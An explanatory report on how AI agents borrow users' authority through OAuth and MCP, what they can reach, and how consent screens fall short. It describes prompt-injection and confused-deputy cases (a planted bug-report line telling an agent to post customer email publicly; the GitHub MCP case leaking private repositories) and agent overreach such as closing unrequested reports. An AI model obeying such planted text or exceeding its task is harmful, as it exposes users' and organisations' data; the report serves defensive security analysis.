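# AI agents that act through a user's OAuth grant: what they can reach, and whether approval prompts hold them back

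## How an agent comes to act through a user's account

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose actions and carries them out in other systems, such as searching a mailbox, editing a file or opening a support ticket. An agent often acts in a user's accounts with authority borrowed from the user. The user approves a connection, the service issues a credential to the agent's software, and the service then applies the user's rights to every request made with that credential. An agent that works this way is called an on-behalf-of agent. The approval usually follows OAuth, a standard that lets one application reach a user's data in another. Web companies adopted OAuth years before such agents existed.

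Anyone about to connect an agent needs to know how much of the account it can reach and whether approval requests would stop it from doing something the user did not want. For example, a developer might connect an agent to a code host (a service where a team keeps its source code and bug reports) and to a mailbox that receives customers' complaints, then ask it to label one new bug report. The agent only needs to read that report and add one label, but the two connections can give it access to much more.

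### Tools and the Model Context Protocol

A language model by itself produces only text. In *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, Granados (2026) describes how the model suggests a list of steps and the user carries them out one by one, opening the calendar, finding the document and creating the ticket. Tools allow the application running the model to carry out such steps instead. A tool is a function with a name, a description in ordinary language and a list of the inputs it takes. In a tool call, the model's output names a tool and fills in the inputs, and the application runs the function and feeds the result back to the model. To label the bug report, the agent needs at least two tool calls, one to fetch the report and one to add the label. The second takes the repository, the report's number and the label's name as inputs.

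The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common standard by which agents find and call such tools. Model Context Protocol (2026), the announcement of the standard's July 2026 version, reports close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. The user runs an application called the "host", such as a chat program or a coding assistant. A client inside the host connects to an MCP server, which offers the tools for a service such as a code-hosting service. The client requests the list of tools, the model picks one, the client sends the call, and the server returns the result.

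Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the standard that covers these exchanges, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them on its own, based on the context and the user's prompts. The developer in the example therefore asks for an outcome, and the model chooses the calls. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, contrasts this with older software, where clicking a button or submitting a form clearly and auditably shows what the user intended. An agent has to infer intent from prose, and sometimes from an image or a forwarded email thread.

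### One connection, step by step

Before OAuth, an application that needed a user's data on another service asked for the user's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the drawbacks. The application had to store the password, typically as readable text. It gained overly broad access, which the user could not limit to part of the data or to a period of time. The user also could not revoke one application's access without revoking access for all of them. OAuth replaces the password with a separate credential for each application. Hardt's example is a printing service that fetches a user's photos from a photo-sharing site.

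The standard defines four roles. In the example, the developer is the user, whom the standard calls the "resource owner", and the agent's application is the client. The authorization server signs the developer in and issues credentials, and the resource server holds the repositories and bug reports. One company often runs both servers. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), a draft revision that is not yet a standard, keeps the same roles and removes features that had proved insecure.

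GitHub, a large code host, documents the sequence for the programs it calls GitHub Apps. With an agent as the client, it runs as follows:

1. The developer chooses to connect the code host, and the agent's application redirects the developer's browser to GitHub. The link carries the application's identifier and should also carry a return address, a random string, and a scrambled copy (a hash) of a secret that the application keeps to itself.
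2. The developer signs in at GitHub, so the agent's application never handles the password. GitHub presents the consent screen, the page on which a user approves a connection. The developer's approval creates the grant: a recorded permission for this application to use this account.
3. GitHub sends the browser back to the return address with a temporary code. The application checks that the random string has come back unchanged and abandons the attempt if it has not.
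4. The application sends the code directly to GitHub, along with its own credentials and the original of the scrambled secret. Someone who had intercepted the code would lack that secret and could not redeem it.
5. GitHub answers with an access token and, by default, a refresh token.
6. The application attaches the access token to its later requests, including the one that adds the label.

An access token is a string that the client sends with each request. GitHub uses "bearer" tokens, which anyone who has the string can use. In many services a token also carries scopes, which GitHub's *Authorizing OAuth apps* describes as named groups of permissions, such as reading a user's data or changing it. GitHub Apps use more specific permissions instead of scopes. In both cases the token can't do more than the user can, so what it can do in practice (its effective access) depends on both the scopes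 or permissions granted and the user's own rights.

GitHub's access token expires after eight hours by default, and its refresh token after six months. The client can exchange the refresh token once with the authorization server for a new access token, with no action by the user. Hardt and colleagues explain that the access token's short life limits the damage if it leaks, but a user can easily mistake its expiry for the end of the agent's access. The developer who connected the agent for one label on a Monday has, by default, connected it for months, and an authorization server may issue a new refresh token at each renewal, which extends the period again. An app's maker can also turn expiry off, though GitHub strongly encourages makers to leave it on.

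This persistence is deliberate. *Position* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025), which argues for verifiable delegation to agents, calls continued access in the user's absence a key requirement behind OAuth 2.0. A calendar application would be of little use if it stopped working whenever its user logged off. An agent, whose next action is hard to predict, likewise keeps a working credential while nobody is watching. The user can end this access by revoking the authorization, after which GitHub rejects the old token.

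### What the service sees when a call arrives

The sample request in GitHub's documentation contains an address, the format of the expected answer, a version date and the access token. A tool call under the current version of MCP contains the name and version of the client application, the name of the tool and the inputs. Neither has a field for the user's task. When the request to add a label arrives, the code host can check that the token is valid and permits labelling. It cannot compare the request with what the developer asked for, because the developer's instruction went only to the agent's application.

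In OAuth, as Hardt and colleagues describe it, the authorization server decides what to allow when it creates a token. If the token itself records the permitted access, the resource server then only needs to validate the token. A request to label the bug report and a request to close every other report in the repository would pass the same check if the permissions covered both.

GitHub attributes a request made with a user's token to that user. If the agent posts a comment, the page shows the developer's photograph with a small badge for the application over it, and the audit log lists the developer as the actor. South complains that agents often act indistinguishably from the people they work for, which leaves gaps in accountability. GitHub's badge partly addresses this by showing colleagues who read the comment that an application was involved, but they still can't tell whether the developer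 wanted it posted.

When an MCP server sits between the agent and the code host, there are two connections. Under the Model Context Protocol's authorization rules, a protected MCP server is itself a resource server. It must accept only tokens issued for its own use and must not pass other tokens along, so it needs another credential to reach a separate code host. In October 2025, South found no full standard for this further step, which often relied on custom implementations. A user who wants to judge this setup has to ask about both connections, because the approval given to the MCP server does not necessarily describe the server's access to the code host.

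### Whose authority the agent uses

The user's grant is one of three arrangements in common use, and they differ in what the user can control.

An agent can instead have its own account or identifier, called an agent identity. GitHub supports this as well as access through a user's grant. According to GitHub, when an app acts as an "installation", the activity is attributed to the app, which can reach resources belonging to the user or organisation that installed it. In the example, the log would then show that the agent's application added the label. GitHub recommends this approach for automation that runs without a user's input. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Senarath, 2025) proposed combining the two approaches in a token that names both the user and the agent, but that version of the draft expired in November 2025.

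In the remaining arrangement, the agent runs on the user's computer and uses logins that are already there, so the user makes no new grant. MCP allows the host to start an MCP server as a local process, and its authorization rules advise builders of such servers to skip the OAuth procedure and take credentials from "the environment", meaning what the computer already makes available to its programs. Suppose a developer signed in to a code-hosting service's command-line program last spring. An agent that can use that login needs no redirect, and the developer never sees a consent screen that mentions the agent. The agent can do whatever the login allows, and the service may be unable to distinguish the agent from the developer.

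Agents that operate a web browser create a similar problem. OpenAI's Operator, released in 2025, let users log in to websites and kept the login as cookies in its browser. These cookies identify the logged-in session, so the site responds to the agent's clicks as it would to the user's. OAuth scopes apply to the site's API and don't restrict what the agent does through the browser. South and colleagues judged this approach insecure because it limited users' ability to revoke access, control permissions and audit what the agent had done.

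One product can mix these arrangements. The developer's agent might reach the mailbox through an OAuth grant and the code host through a login left on the laptop, in which case the mailbox's consent screen would not cover its access to the code. The first thing to establish about any agent is therefore how it reaches each account, before the wording of any consent screen.

### The two moments at which the user decides

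With a user's grant, the user may face a decision at two different times, and different companies are usually responsible for the two screens.

The service normally shows the consent screen once, when the user connects the software. At that point the agent has no task yet, or only the first of many. The user approves categories of access, such as reading and changing the contents of repositories, before they can know which actions the agent will take.

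A permission prompt comes later, while the agent is working. The agent's application shows it to the user, who can allow or deny one action. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the host is responsible for enforcing consent requirements and handling the user's decisions. The developer might see a request to add the label "crash" to report 212, with buttons to allow or refuse it. The prompt is far more specific than the consent screen, and it appears when the user has a task in mind to compare it with.

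The prompt to approve a tool call is also far less certain to appear. Model Context Protocol states that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny a tool call, and that applications should present confirmation prompts. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation rather than a requirement, and the same document leaves the form of user interaction to each implementer. An application that runs every call without asking can therefore still conform to the protocol. The code host receives the same request whether the developer approved the call, clicked through the prompt without reading it, or never saw a prompt.

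MCP servers can also request confirmation from the user. Under the July 2026 version, a server may respond to a call by requesting further input, and the client then repeats the call with the user's reply attached. In Model Context Protocol's announcement, the database company Supabase said it wanted to use this before starting a project that costs money or running a query that would delete data. The request would then come from the company whose system the action affects, although the agent's application would still have to show it to the user.

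### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

A model receives the user's instruction and the results of its tool calls in much the same form, as text that it processes together. Prompt injection exploits this with text in a page, file or message that an agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. The writer of that text does not need access to the user's account or computer. They can leave it anywhere the agent will later read, such as a public bug report or a mailbox, which anyone with the address can write to.

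A misread sentence becomes a security problem because of the authority the agent holds. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when it has authority from one party and someone else gets it to use that authority for their own ends. The deputy has genuine credentials and is allowed to act, but it carries out the wrong person's wishes. MCP's authorization rules list confused deputy attacks among the dangers that implementers must address.

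In the example, a stranger could write a bug report with a line asking any agent that reads it to copy a customer's email into a public comment. An agent that complied would read the mailbox with one valid token and post the comment with another. Each service would receive a properly authorised request from the developer's account. The random string and the scrambled secret in the OAuth exchange would not prevent this, because they are meant to keep tokens from unauthorised parties, and the developer approved the application that holds these tokens.

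An agent can overreach, or act beyond what the user's task asked for, even when no attacker is involved. It might label the report correctly, then find a dozen similar reports, relabel them and close two as duplicates. This may happen simply because the agent interpreted the request too broadly, and at the code host its actions would look like the developer's own.

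## Working out what the agent can reach

An agent's effective access is the overlap between the permissions on its credential and the user's own rights. The agent can close a bug report that nobody asked it to touch if that action falls within the overlap. A user can estimate the overlap before connecting the agent, without knowing how well the model behaves.

### Where scopes and rights overlap

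A token can perform only the actions that both its scopes and the user's own rights allow. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* gives an example in which the user's rights are the tighter limit. A token with "admin:org", the scope for running an organisation's account, gives no administrative access if its owner does not own the organisation. The scope can also be the tighter limit. If an organisation's owner issues a token with only "read:user", the token can read only the owner's profile and public information.

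Either limit could keep an agent's reach small, but many accounts hold far more rights than anyone uses. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud accounts, in which identities used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a study of 447,000 GitHub workflows (scripts that run automatically in a repository), 99.8% of which had more access than they needed. Neither figure concerns AI agents, but an agent that works through a user's grant inherits the same kind of surplus. People mostly leave their surplus rights unused and may not remember having them, whereas an agent chooses from whatever tools it has. The paper also cites a test of 11 language-model agents across 544 scenarios, in which six of the agents picked a more privileged tool than the task required in over 30% of cases.

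An agent with several connections can reach the overlap for every connection. It can also combine them, as in the earlier example of a customer's email copied into a public comment, although neither consent screen mentions such a transfer.

### Counting the reach of one GitHub token

Parkinson and colleagues work through a case similar to the developer's. A coding assistant connects to GitHub through GitHub's own MCP server, using a classic personal access token with the "repo" scope that the user has supplied. A personal access token is a password-like string that a user creates in their account settings, and "classic" is the older and broader type. This token gives the assistant about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and they work on any repository the user can access. The user asks for a summary of the open issues (GitHub's name for bug reports and similar requests) in one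 repository, which requires only two read-only tools and access to that repository.

The paper defines an agent's "effective authority" as the set of operation-resource pairs it can bring about, such as "write code" paired with "repository A". Counting these pairs shows how much authority the agent has beyond what its task needs. A later example supposes a user with 50 repositories, 48 of them private. Forty tools in 50 repositories make 2,000 pairs, 800 of which can change something, and the task needs only two. The true total would be lower, because the user may have only read access to some repositories and a few tools do not act on a single repository. The count is also a poor measure of harm, since reading one repository that contains customer data could matter more than several hundred of the other pairs combined.

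The developer who wants one bug report labelled has to give the agent slightly more access than the user who wants a summary, because adding a label is a write operation. According to GitHub's (2026) tool list for its MCP server, the job takes "issue_read" and "issue_write", which both require the "repo" scope. Besides adding labels, "issue_write" can change a report's title, text and assignees, and open or close it. An agent with only these two tools could therefore still rewrite or close every report in the repository.

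A developer who grants an agent the "repo" scope lets it do nearly everything they can do themselves in everyday work on code. According to GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*, the scope covers reading and writing code, managing who else can collaborate on a repository, and managing webhooks, which automatically send notices of events to an outside address. It also covers some things that belong to an organisation, including its projects and team memberships. Deleting a repository requires a separate scope, "delete_repo", and full management of an organisation also requires a separate scope.

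### Whether an OAuth grant reaches as far

The user generates a personal access token, chooses its scopes and pastes it into the agent's configuration. Unlike an OAuth grant, this process has no redirect or consent screen naming the agent, and it doesn't tell GitHub which program will hold the token. The figure of 40 tools therefore applies to personal access tokens, and whether it also applies to OAuth depends on how the agent's maker registered the software with GitHub.

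If the maker registered an OAuth app, the same scope gives the agent about as much access. In its comparison of the two kinds of app, GitHub states that an authorised OAuth app can access the resources the user can, limited by scopes. An OAuth app has to request "repo" to work with issues, so the developer can't grant access to bug reports in private repositories without also granting access to the code.

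Organisations can reduce this reach. GitHub's *About OAuth app access restrictions* describes a setting, on by default for new organisations, that blocks unapproved OAuth apps from an organisation's private resources. Without it, any OAuth app that one member authorises can also reach those resources. Some apps that GitHub classes as "privileged" can still access organisation data when the restriction is on, and the setting doesn't protect the developer's personal repositories.

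With GitHub Apps, the other type of registration, whoever installs the app chooses which repositories it can reach, and the app can request access to issues separately from code. GitHub's documentation mentions an app that manages issues, labels and milestones with no access to code, which is close to what the developer's task requires.

| Credential | Repositories it reaches | Issues without code? | When it ends |
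|---|---|---|---|
| Classic personal token with "repo" | All the user can access, unless an organisation blocks such tokens | No | On a date the user may set, or after a year unused |
| OAuth app token with "repo" | All the user can access, except where an organisation restricts the app | No | When someone revokes it, or after a year unused |
| GitHub App token for a user | Those chosen at installation, within the user's own rights | Yes | After eight hours by default, but renewable |
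| Fine-grained personal token | Those the user selects from one owner, plus reading of public ones | Yes | On the date the user sets, if any, or after a year unused |

GitHub's MCP server can use any of these. According to its setup guide, the hosted version uses OAuth by default in several popular code editors, which limits the server to the scopes the user approves. Under OAuth, the server requests further scopes when a tool needs them (GitHub, 2026). An agent may therefore start with less access than the classic token would give it. But where the connection relies on scopes, the agent needs the broad "repo" scope as soon as it tries to read a private bug report.

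Each host application has to set up either a GitHub App or an OAuth app for this connection, so two editors could have quite different access through the same MCP server. The choice also affects how long access lasts. GitHub (2025) recommended OAuth for the server over personal tokens because it provides short-lived credentials that renew automatically. That description fits GitHub Apps, but according to GitHub's comparison page, OAuth app tokens stay active until the customer revokes them. Knowing only that an agent "connects with OAuth" is therefore not enough for a user to tell which repositories it can reach or for how long.

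The list of tools an agent displays doesn't reliably show what it can reach. GitHub's server hides tools that a classic token's scopes don't cover. With a fine-grained token, it shows every tool and GitHub rejects calls that exceed the token's permissions, so the list overstates the agent's access. It is more dangerous when the list understates that access, as it can in read-only mode. This mode removes every tool that writes, but the token keeps its write permissions, so the restriction holds only while the agent has no other way to use the token.

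### One grant for every later task

A user connects an agent once and then gives it different work each day. The grant has to cover the most demanding job, so it is broader than most jobs need. If the developer asks for a label on Monday and a repair to a failing build on Wednesday, the agent needs permission to write code for the repair. It still has that permission, and could change the product, when the developer asks for another label on Thursday. South sees a conflict between approving a flexible agent's access in advance and least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its job requires.

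The gap grows over time. According to GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation*, GitHub automatically revokes an OAuth token after a year without use, but an agent that checks the bug reports every week never reaches that limit. An OAuth app's access also changes as the user's own rights change. If the developer joins a confidential project in June, an unrestricted grant from March will cover that project's repositories too, without anyone approving the addition.

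Revoking the authorisation invalidates the tokens, but it may not undo everything the software set up while it had access. GitHub warns that deleting an OAuth app's token does not automatically disable the webhooks the app created. A developer who disconnects an agent should therefore also check the repository's webhooks.

### Operators and operands

Narrower scopes would clearly help the developer, and GitHub Apps already split "repo" into separate permissions for issues and code. But *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that no amount of splitting will make a scope match a task. A scope names an operator, which is a kind of action such as "transfer". The user's task specifies an operation, which is the operator plus its operands, the particular values it acts on.

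Their example is a request to transfer $100 to Bob. Under OAuth, the bank can only check whether the agent may make transfers. It isn't told that the user authorised only one transfer, of $100, to Bob, even though the instruction is clear. The same problem applies to the developer's request, "Add the label 'crash' to report 212". The request specifies a repository, a report number and a label, but the scope records none of them.

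Sharma and colleagues give three reasons why scopes can't be made fine enough to match what a user intends. First, a separate permission for every combination of recipient, account and amount would soon make the list unmanageable. Second, amounts vary continuously, so a bank that offered "transfer up to $500" would still allow a $499 transfer when the user meant $100. Third, some values don't exist at the time of approval. If a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of their balance at one bank from an account at another, the amount depends on the balance when the agent checks it.

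An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests allows an application to put concrete values into a request for permission. Sharma and colleagues reply that the user would then have to approve every call separately again. That may be acceptable for a single large payment, but it becomes hard to sustain when the agent has to make five or more calls, as in 26 of their 100 test tasks.

They also simulated calls that kept the permitted operator but changed its operands, such as the amount or the recipient. A check based on operators allowed every one. This is almost true by definition, since a check that ignores operands can't reject a call because of them, but it does show that ordinary scopes don't catch such calls indirectly.

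The argument is weaker where a service lets users select particular resources. A fine-grained GitHub token can name the repositories it covers, and a repository is an operand. Naming only one would reduce the 50 repositories in the earlier count to one. But the token still couldn't limit the agent to report 212 rather than report 213, or let it label a report without also letting it close one. Such details matter in a bank transfer, where the user cares about the amount and the recipient. To narrow an agent's access, Sharma and colleagues propose deriving its permissions from the task.

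### Logins already on the machine

A coding agent on a developer's computer can often reach more than the one credential and one set of tools that the calculation has assumed so far. Git, the program that most developers use to track changes to code, can keep a token in memory temporarily or read it from a plain text file before every request. GitHub's instructions for running its MCP server locally suggest storing the token in an environment variable, a named value that programs on the machine can read, or in a small settings file. Some host applications require users to write the token directly into their configuration.

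A coding agent that can run commands under the developer's account may be able to use these tokens, and may also be able to use any other service whose command-line program is still signed in, such as a cloud provider or a database. Each login gives the agent whatever access both the login's permissions and the developer's own rights allow. The developer may have created some of these logins years earlier for a different purpose.

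Parkinson and colleagues' definition of effective authority covers this case, because it counts both what an agent can do directly and what it can do through any credential or tool server it can reach. They say their most demanding assumption is that every such route passes through one component that keeps track of this authority, and they name credentials inside tools as one reason the assumption may fail. A developer can run into the same problem on a small scale by connecting the agent through a GitHub App limited to one repository while leaving a classic token with "repo" scope in a file beside the project. The App's limit doesn't apply to the token, which gives the agent access to the developer's other repositories.

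An inventory for a local agent therefore has to start with the command-line programs signed in on the machine, the tokens stored in environment variables and settings files, and what each of them can do. GitHub advises using separate tokens for separate projects, which shortens the list of what each token can do. It also advises restricting who can read the files that hold tokens, but this helps little against an agent that runs as the same user.

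### The case for lending the user's own access

Letting an agent borrow a person's access still has advantages over giving it an account of its own. The first is that the service will refuse anything the user could not have done, however badly the agent misreads its task. A junior developer's agent can't change settings that the junior developer can't change. If the person leaves the company and loses access to its repositories, an OAuth token acting for them loses it too. An installed GitHub App with its own identity keeps working after the person who installed it has gone, which is useful for automation, but someone else then has to notice that it still has access.

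Existing services can also stay as they are. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) give the example of an employee's assistant that inherits the employee's rights to documents, so the organisation does not have to rewrite its access rules for agents. They consider it infeasible to list in advance every action an agent might need, and think it more realistic to limit the agent to resources its user can already access.

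A shared agent account, the usual alternative to separate user grants, can be worse. Suppose ten developers share one, and each has a private repository that the others can't see. To serve all ten, the account needs access to all ten repositories. Unless the agent reliably checks who is asking, each developer can then reach the other nine repositories through it. Separate grants would have prevented this without any new mechanism.

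These points favour using the user's rights as an upper limit on the agent's, but they don't show that the agent should receive all of those rights or appear to be the user while exercising them. Ibrahim and Li themselves want agents to have distinct identities even as they reuse the existing rules. The limit also protects some users much better than others, because a junior developer's rights restrict the agent tightly and an administrator's hardly restrict it at all. In a paper for the OpenID Foundation, South finds that existing OAuth frameworks work well when an agent stays within one organisation's systems and acts while its user is present, but expects them to fall short when agents cross between organisations, run unattended or serve several people at once.

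### When one person's agent answers a group

The last of those situations violates the calculation's assumption that the person whose rights the agent uses is also the person who sees the results. Kolhe (2026), in *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience*, retells a scenario from the OpenID Foundation's paper. A chief financial officer adds an agent to a channel in Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent signs in with the officer's credentials. A junior analyst in the channel asks about the third-quarter compensation budget. The agent fetches budget spreadsheets and executives' salary schedules, which the officer is allowed to read, and posts an answer that reveals the chief executive's pay to everyone in the channel.

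No attacker was involved, and every access check gave the correct result. The document store checked whether the officer could open the files, but it couldn't check who would read the answer, because the request came from the officer's account and didn't indicate that the answer would go to a channel. The same arrangement can also let colleagues act with the officer's authority. If the agent can approve expenses, a message from the analyst might be enough to make it do so, unless the agent's software separates people who may give it orders from those who may only ask questions.

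Under the earlier rule, the safe set of documents for such a channel is the overlap of the token's scopes, the officer's rights and the rights of everyone who can read the reply. Kolhe proposes calculating this overlap before the agent fetches anything, so that the salary file never enters its working text. Kolhe leads product strategy for AI agents at Okta, which sells identity and access software, and so has a commercial interest in that answer. The diagnosis does not depend on the product, however, because South's paper, from which Kolhe took the scenario, had already found no popular protocol that supports agents shared by people with different permissions. Kolhe does not dwell on the drawback that in a large channel the overlap shrinks to what the least privileged member may see, which may leave the agent of little use to the officer who connected it.

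Until services can make such a check, the practical course is to treat an agent's membership of a channel as part of its reach. An agent that answers forty colleagues in a channel may pose very different risks from one that answers only its owner in a private conversation, even if both hold the same token. Adding someone to the channel changes the agent's exposure without changing its grant.

### Private repositories, read and published

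In May 2025 Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of the security firm Invariant Labs reported a case in which broad access of this kind did damage through GitHub's MCP server. Parkinson and colleagues recount that a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. The user had the right to read that code and to post in public, but the task didn't require doing both, and the user had not meant to let the agent do either for that purpose. The report came from researchers looking for weaknesses, so it shows what an attacker could get the agent to do, not how often this happens to customers.

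Explanations of the cause differ. Parkinson and colleagues point to the agent having private data, text from strangers and a channel to the outside at the same time. Each call the agent makes may look proper on its own, so a service that examines calls one by one will miss the pattern. Kolhe, writing about four other vulnerabilities disclosed between June and October 2025, blames systems that check permission when an agent retrieves data but don't check who receives the output. That explanation fits three of the four cases well but fits the fourth, at the software company ServiceNow, rather poorly, because the system there had failed to establish who was making the request.

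According to Kolhe, Microsoft deployed a fix after researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a victim's files. Anthropic's MCP server for Slack had a comparable weakness, but the company archived the server instead of patching it. Fixing or withdrawing one product closes one route for leaking data, but it doesn't narrow the access users have granted.

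Parkinson and colleagues conclude that a fine-grained token limited to reading the one public repository would have prevented the attack in the GitHub case. They add that people don't use such tokens because the user's next task, repairing a failing build, needs permission to write code, and the task after that may need another repository.

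## What the consent screen tells the user

The consent screen shows fairly reliably which software is requesting access and the broad kinds of access it requests. It is a poor guide to what the agent will do later, and some employees never see it.

### Microsoft's prompt from top to bottom

Suppose the developer's employer keeps the complaints mailbox with Microsoft. When an agent's application requests access, the developer sees a prompt from Entra, Microsoft's system for managing sign-ins and permissions. Microsoft documents eleven parts of this prompt.

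Microsoft's consent prompt first shows an identifier for the user's account, which is worth checking for anyone who has both a personal and a work account. Below it are the title, "Permissions requested", and the application's logo and name. The application's maker supplies the logo and name, and Microsoft does not validate who owns them, so a familiar name is weak evidence of who made the app. The publisher line is better evidence. A blue "verified" badge means that the publisher has confirmed its identity through a Microsoft partner account. Otherwise, the prompt shows "Unverified" in place of the publisher's name. The prompt also shows whether Microsoft itself published the app, and it can include a certification logo if the app has passed a check of its security and compliance practices.

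These details help the developer decide whether the software comes from the company they had in mind. They are little help in predicting how the agent will behave, since a verified publisher's agent can still be vulnerable to prompt injection.

The prompt lists the permissions next. The service that holds the data writes the description of each permission, so the app's maker can't soften the wording, but the user has to click an arrow beside a permission to read its description. The prompt ends with a link to a page where users can review and remove non-Microsoft applications, and another for reporting a suspicious app.

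None of the consent screen's eleven parts shows an end date for the agent's access or identifies the messages and files it will open. The screen also omits the user's own rights, which, together with the granted permissions, determine what the agent can reach.

The missing end date matters because the approval stays in force after the user leaves the app. Microsoft shows the prompt at sign-in only if it finds no record of earlier consent to the permissions the app requires. *OAuthHub* (Li, Tian and Jin, 2026) reports that most providers end an app's access only after it has gone unused for six months, and that a few never end it. Google lets users limit some kinds of sharing to 30 or 180 days, but warns that they may have to ask the third party to delete data it already holds.

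### Refusing part of a request

Microsoft's description of the prompt doesn't mention a checkbox for declining one permission while accepting the rest. Google's consent screen has such checkboxes when an app asks for at least two permissions beyond basic sign-in, or for one such permission together with sign-in, according to Google's *How to handle granular permissions*. If an app asks for a single permission without sign-in, the user can only accept or refuse the request.

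The checkboxes let a user accept or refuse each permission, but not accept only part of one. The developer could allow mail and untick the calendar, but couldn't use the boxes to limit the agent to customers' complaints. With a single tick, a user can accept a Google permission that lets an agent read and permanently delete any of their Gmail messages, as well as compose and send new ones.

App makers often have no narrower permission to request. Li and colleagues installed 62 apps that connect to Google accounts and compared what each requested with what its description implied it needed. They judged that 50 requested too much. In one example, an Uber feature needs travel details from flight confirmations but must request access to every email because Gmail offers no more suitable permission.

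Partial consent has also spread slowly. Google proposed it in 2018, but Balash, Wu and colleagues (2021) found in *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts* that popular services such as Dropbox and Zoom still used all-or-nothing screens. Google (2025) extended the boxes to web apps and add-ons written in Apps Script, its tool for automating its office products. The change applied only to new grants, so scripts that users had already authorised kept all their permissions. A developer can also make a script stop if the user withholds any permission, in which case unticking one box amounts to refusing the tool. Cloudflare's *From all-or-nothing to task-based OAuth consent* announces optional permissions for its internet services, but these also depend on developers including them in their requests.

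### When an administrator decides

In an organisation, the person who uses the agent may not be the person who consents to it. Microsoft lets an organisation stop ordinary users from consenting, or let them consent only to certain applications and permissions. An employee who tries to approve something they aren't authorised to gets a message to ask an administrator. Some organisations let employees send that request from the prompt.

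Administrators with a sufficiently senior role see an extra checkbox on Microsoft's ordinary prompt, off by default, that gives consent on behalf of everyone in the organisation. Once an administrator has given this consent, Microsoft does not prompt other users unless someone revokes it or the app adds permissions. A new colleague could therefore start using the agent without ever having seen a list of what it can reach. The agent still acts within each user's own rights, but everyone depends on the administrator to have checked the list carefully.

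### A list written before the work

For conventional software, permissions approved in advance can come close to describing what the software will do. Li and colleagues were able to infer what the 62 apps they studied needed from the apps' descriptions, and to sort the apps by when they needed data. Seven needed it only at installation, 36 when the user did something, and 19 on a schedule. A digital photo frame that fetches new pictures every day will probably still do so next month.

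Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* that install-time permissions only make sense if people know beforehand which resources an application needs. An agent works out what it needs as it runs, partly from what it reads. If the developer asks it to deal with the morning's complaints, one email might call for a refund record and the next for a message to a supplier. The consent screen could have listed permission to send mail, but it could not have named the supplier, because the customer had not yet written the complaint.

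More detailed wording would not solve this. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) describes agents as having "an arbitrary range of actions", and a consent screen would become unreadable long before it listed them all. Wu and colleagues nevertheless think install-time permissions could suit the OAuth connection itself, and they propose separate controls over the data an agent uses for each request.

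### Whether people read and understand the screens

Research on whether users notice and understand permission screens long predates AI agents. Android phones once showed an app's permissions only before installation, and the user could accept all of them or cancel. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 others in a laboratory. In both studies, 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions during an installation. The online survey also asked each person what three permissions allowed an app to do, and only 3% answered all three questions correctly. But 20% of the laboratory participants could describe an occasion when permissions had made them cancel an installation.

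*My Profile Is My Password, Verify Me!* (Egelman, 2013) tested whether the content of a consent dialog changes what people do. Participants in a laboratory could use their Facebook accounts to log in to other websites. Egelman varied the dialog's layout, the amount of data each site requested and the site's trustworthiness. None of these had an observable effect, probably because participants did not read the dialogs. Still, 88% broadly understood what data the sites would collect, and 15% refused to use the Facebook login. Egelman attributes this to their familiarity with such dialogs from earlier logins. That familiarity could mislead someone connecting an agent, which may request much broader access than an ordinary login does.

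Users' understanding also depends on how a service groups its permissions. In *Cognitive Disconnect*, Robinson and Bonneau (2014) surveyed 600 online workers about an invented website that used Facebook's real login messages. Half saw requests to read data and correctly identified about 80% of the permissions on average. The other half saw a request to "post to Facebook for you", which covered eight separate write permissions. They identified 26% of these, though guessing would have scored about 50%, and only 9% of this group realised that the site could add and modify photos.

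Facebook told the researchers that it had grouped the write permissions to simplify them. Comparing read and write permissions doesn't fully isolate the effect of grouping, because they may differ in other ways that affect understanding. The result still suggests that users may have trouble understanding broad permissions such as GitHub's "repo".

In a second survey, of 300 workers, respondents based their guesses about what a site could do partly on its purpose. When the permissions were identical, 22% expected the photo-sharing site Flickr to be able to change their photos, while 8% expected this of the travel site TripAdvisor. Users of a general-purpose agent have no comparable clue, because the agent has no single purpose.

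Balash and colleagues studied apps that people had actually linked to their Google accounts. In spring 2021 they surveyed 432 Google users, 214 of whom returned and installed a browser extension that read the list of apps linked to their accounts. Among the 143 with at least one third-party app, 49% had not known that at least one of these apps could access their account data. A third could not recall authorising one of them, and 80% rarely or never reviewed the list. The apps had held access for an average of 285 days. A few participants took Google's involvement as a recommendation, including one who thought an app must be okay because it had "partnered with Google".

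In a more recent study, Li and colleagues asked 100 people about requests from Zoom, Uber and the note-taking app Notability. Between 91% and 97% understood how much access each request would give, and over 40% leaned towards refusing each one. Narrower permissions made people less reluctant. For Zoom, the share leaning towards refusal fell from 42.5% to 12%.

This seems to contradict Egelman, who found that the amount of data requested made no difference. The most likely explanation is that participants were in different settings. Li and colleagues drew attention to the wording by asking what the permission allowed before asking whether the person would grant it, while Egelman's participants were trying to get into a website. People can apparently understand a clear request and care how broad it is, but often don't look at it when they are busy setting something up.

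### What people would let an assistant use

Wu and colleagues studied choices about AI agents directly, but with invented scenarios instead of real consent screens. They recruited 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 questions about sharing data with tools such as a travel-booking service. The options were to share always, share but be asked next time, refuse but be asked next time, or never share. In five of the questions, the assistant also requested data that the task did not need. Every question came with a warning that this might happen.

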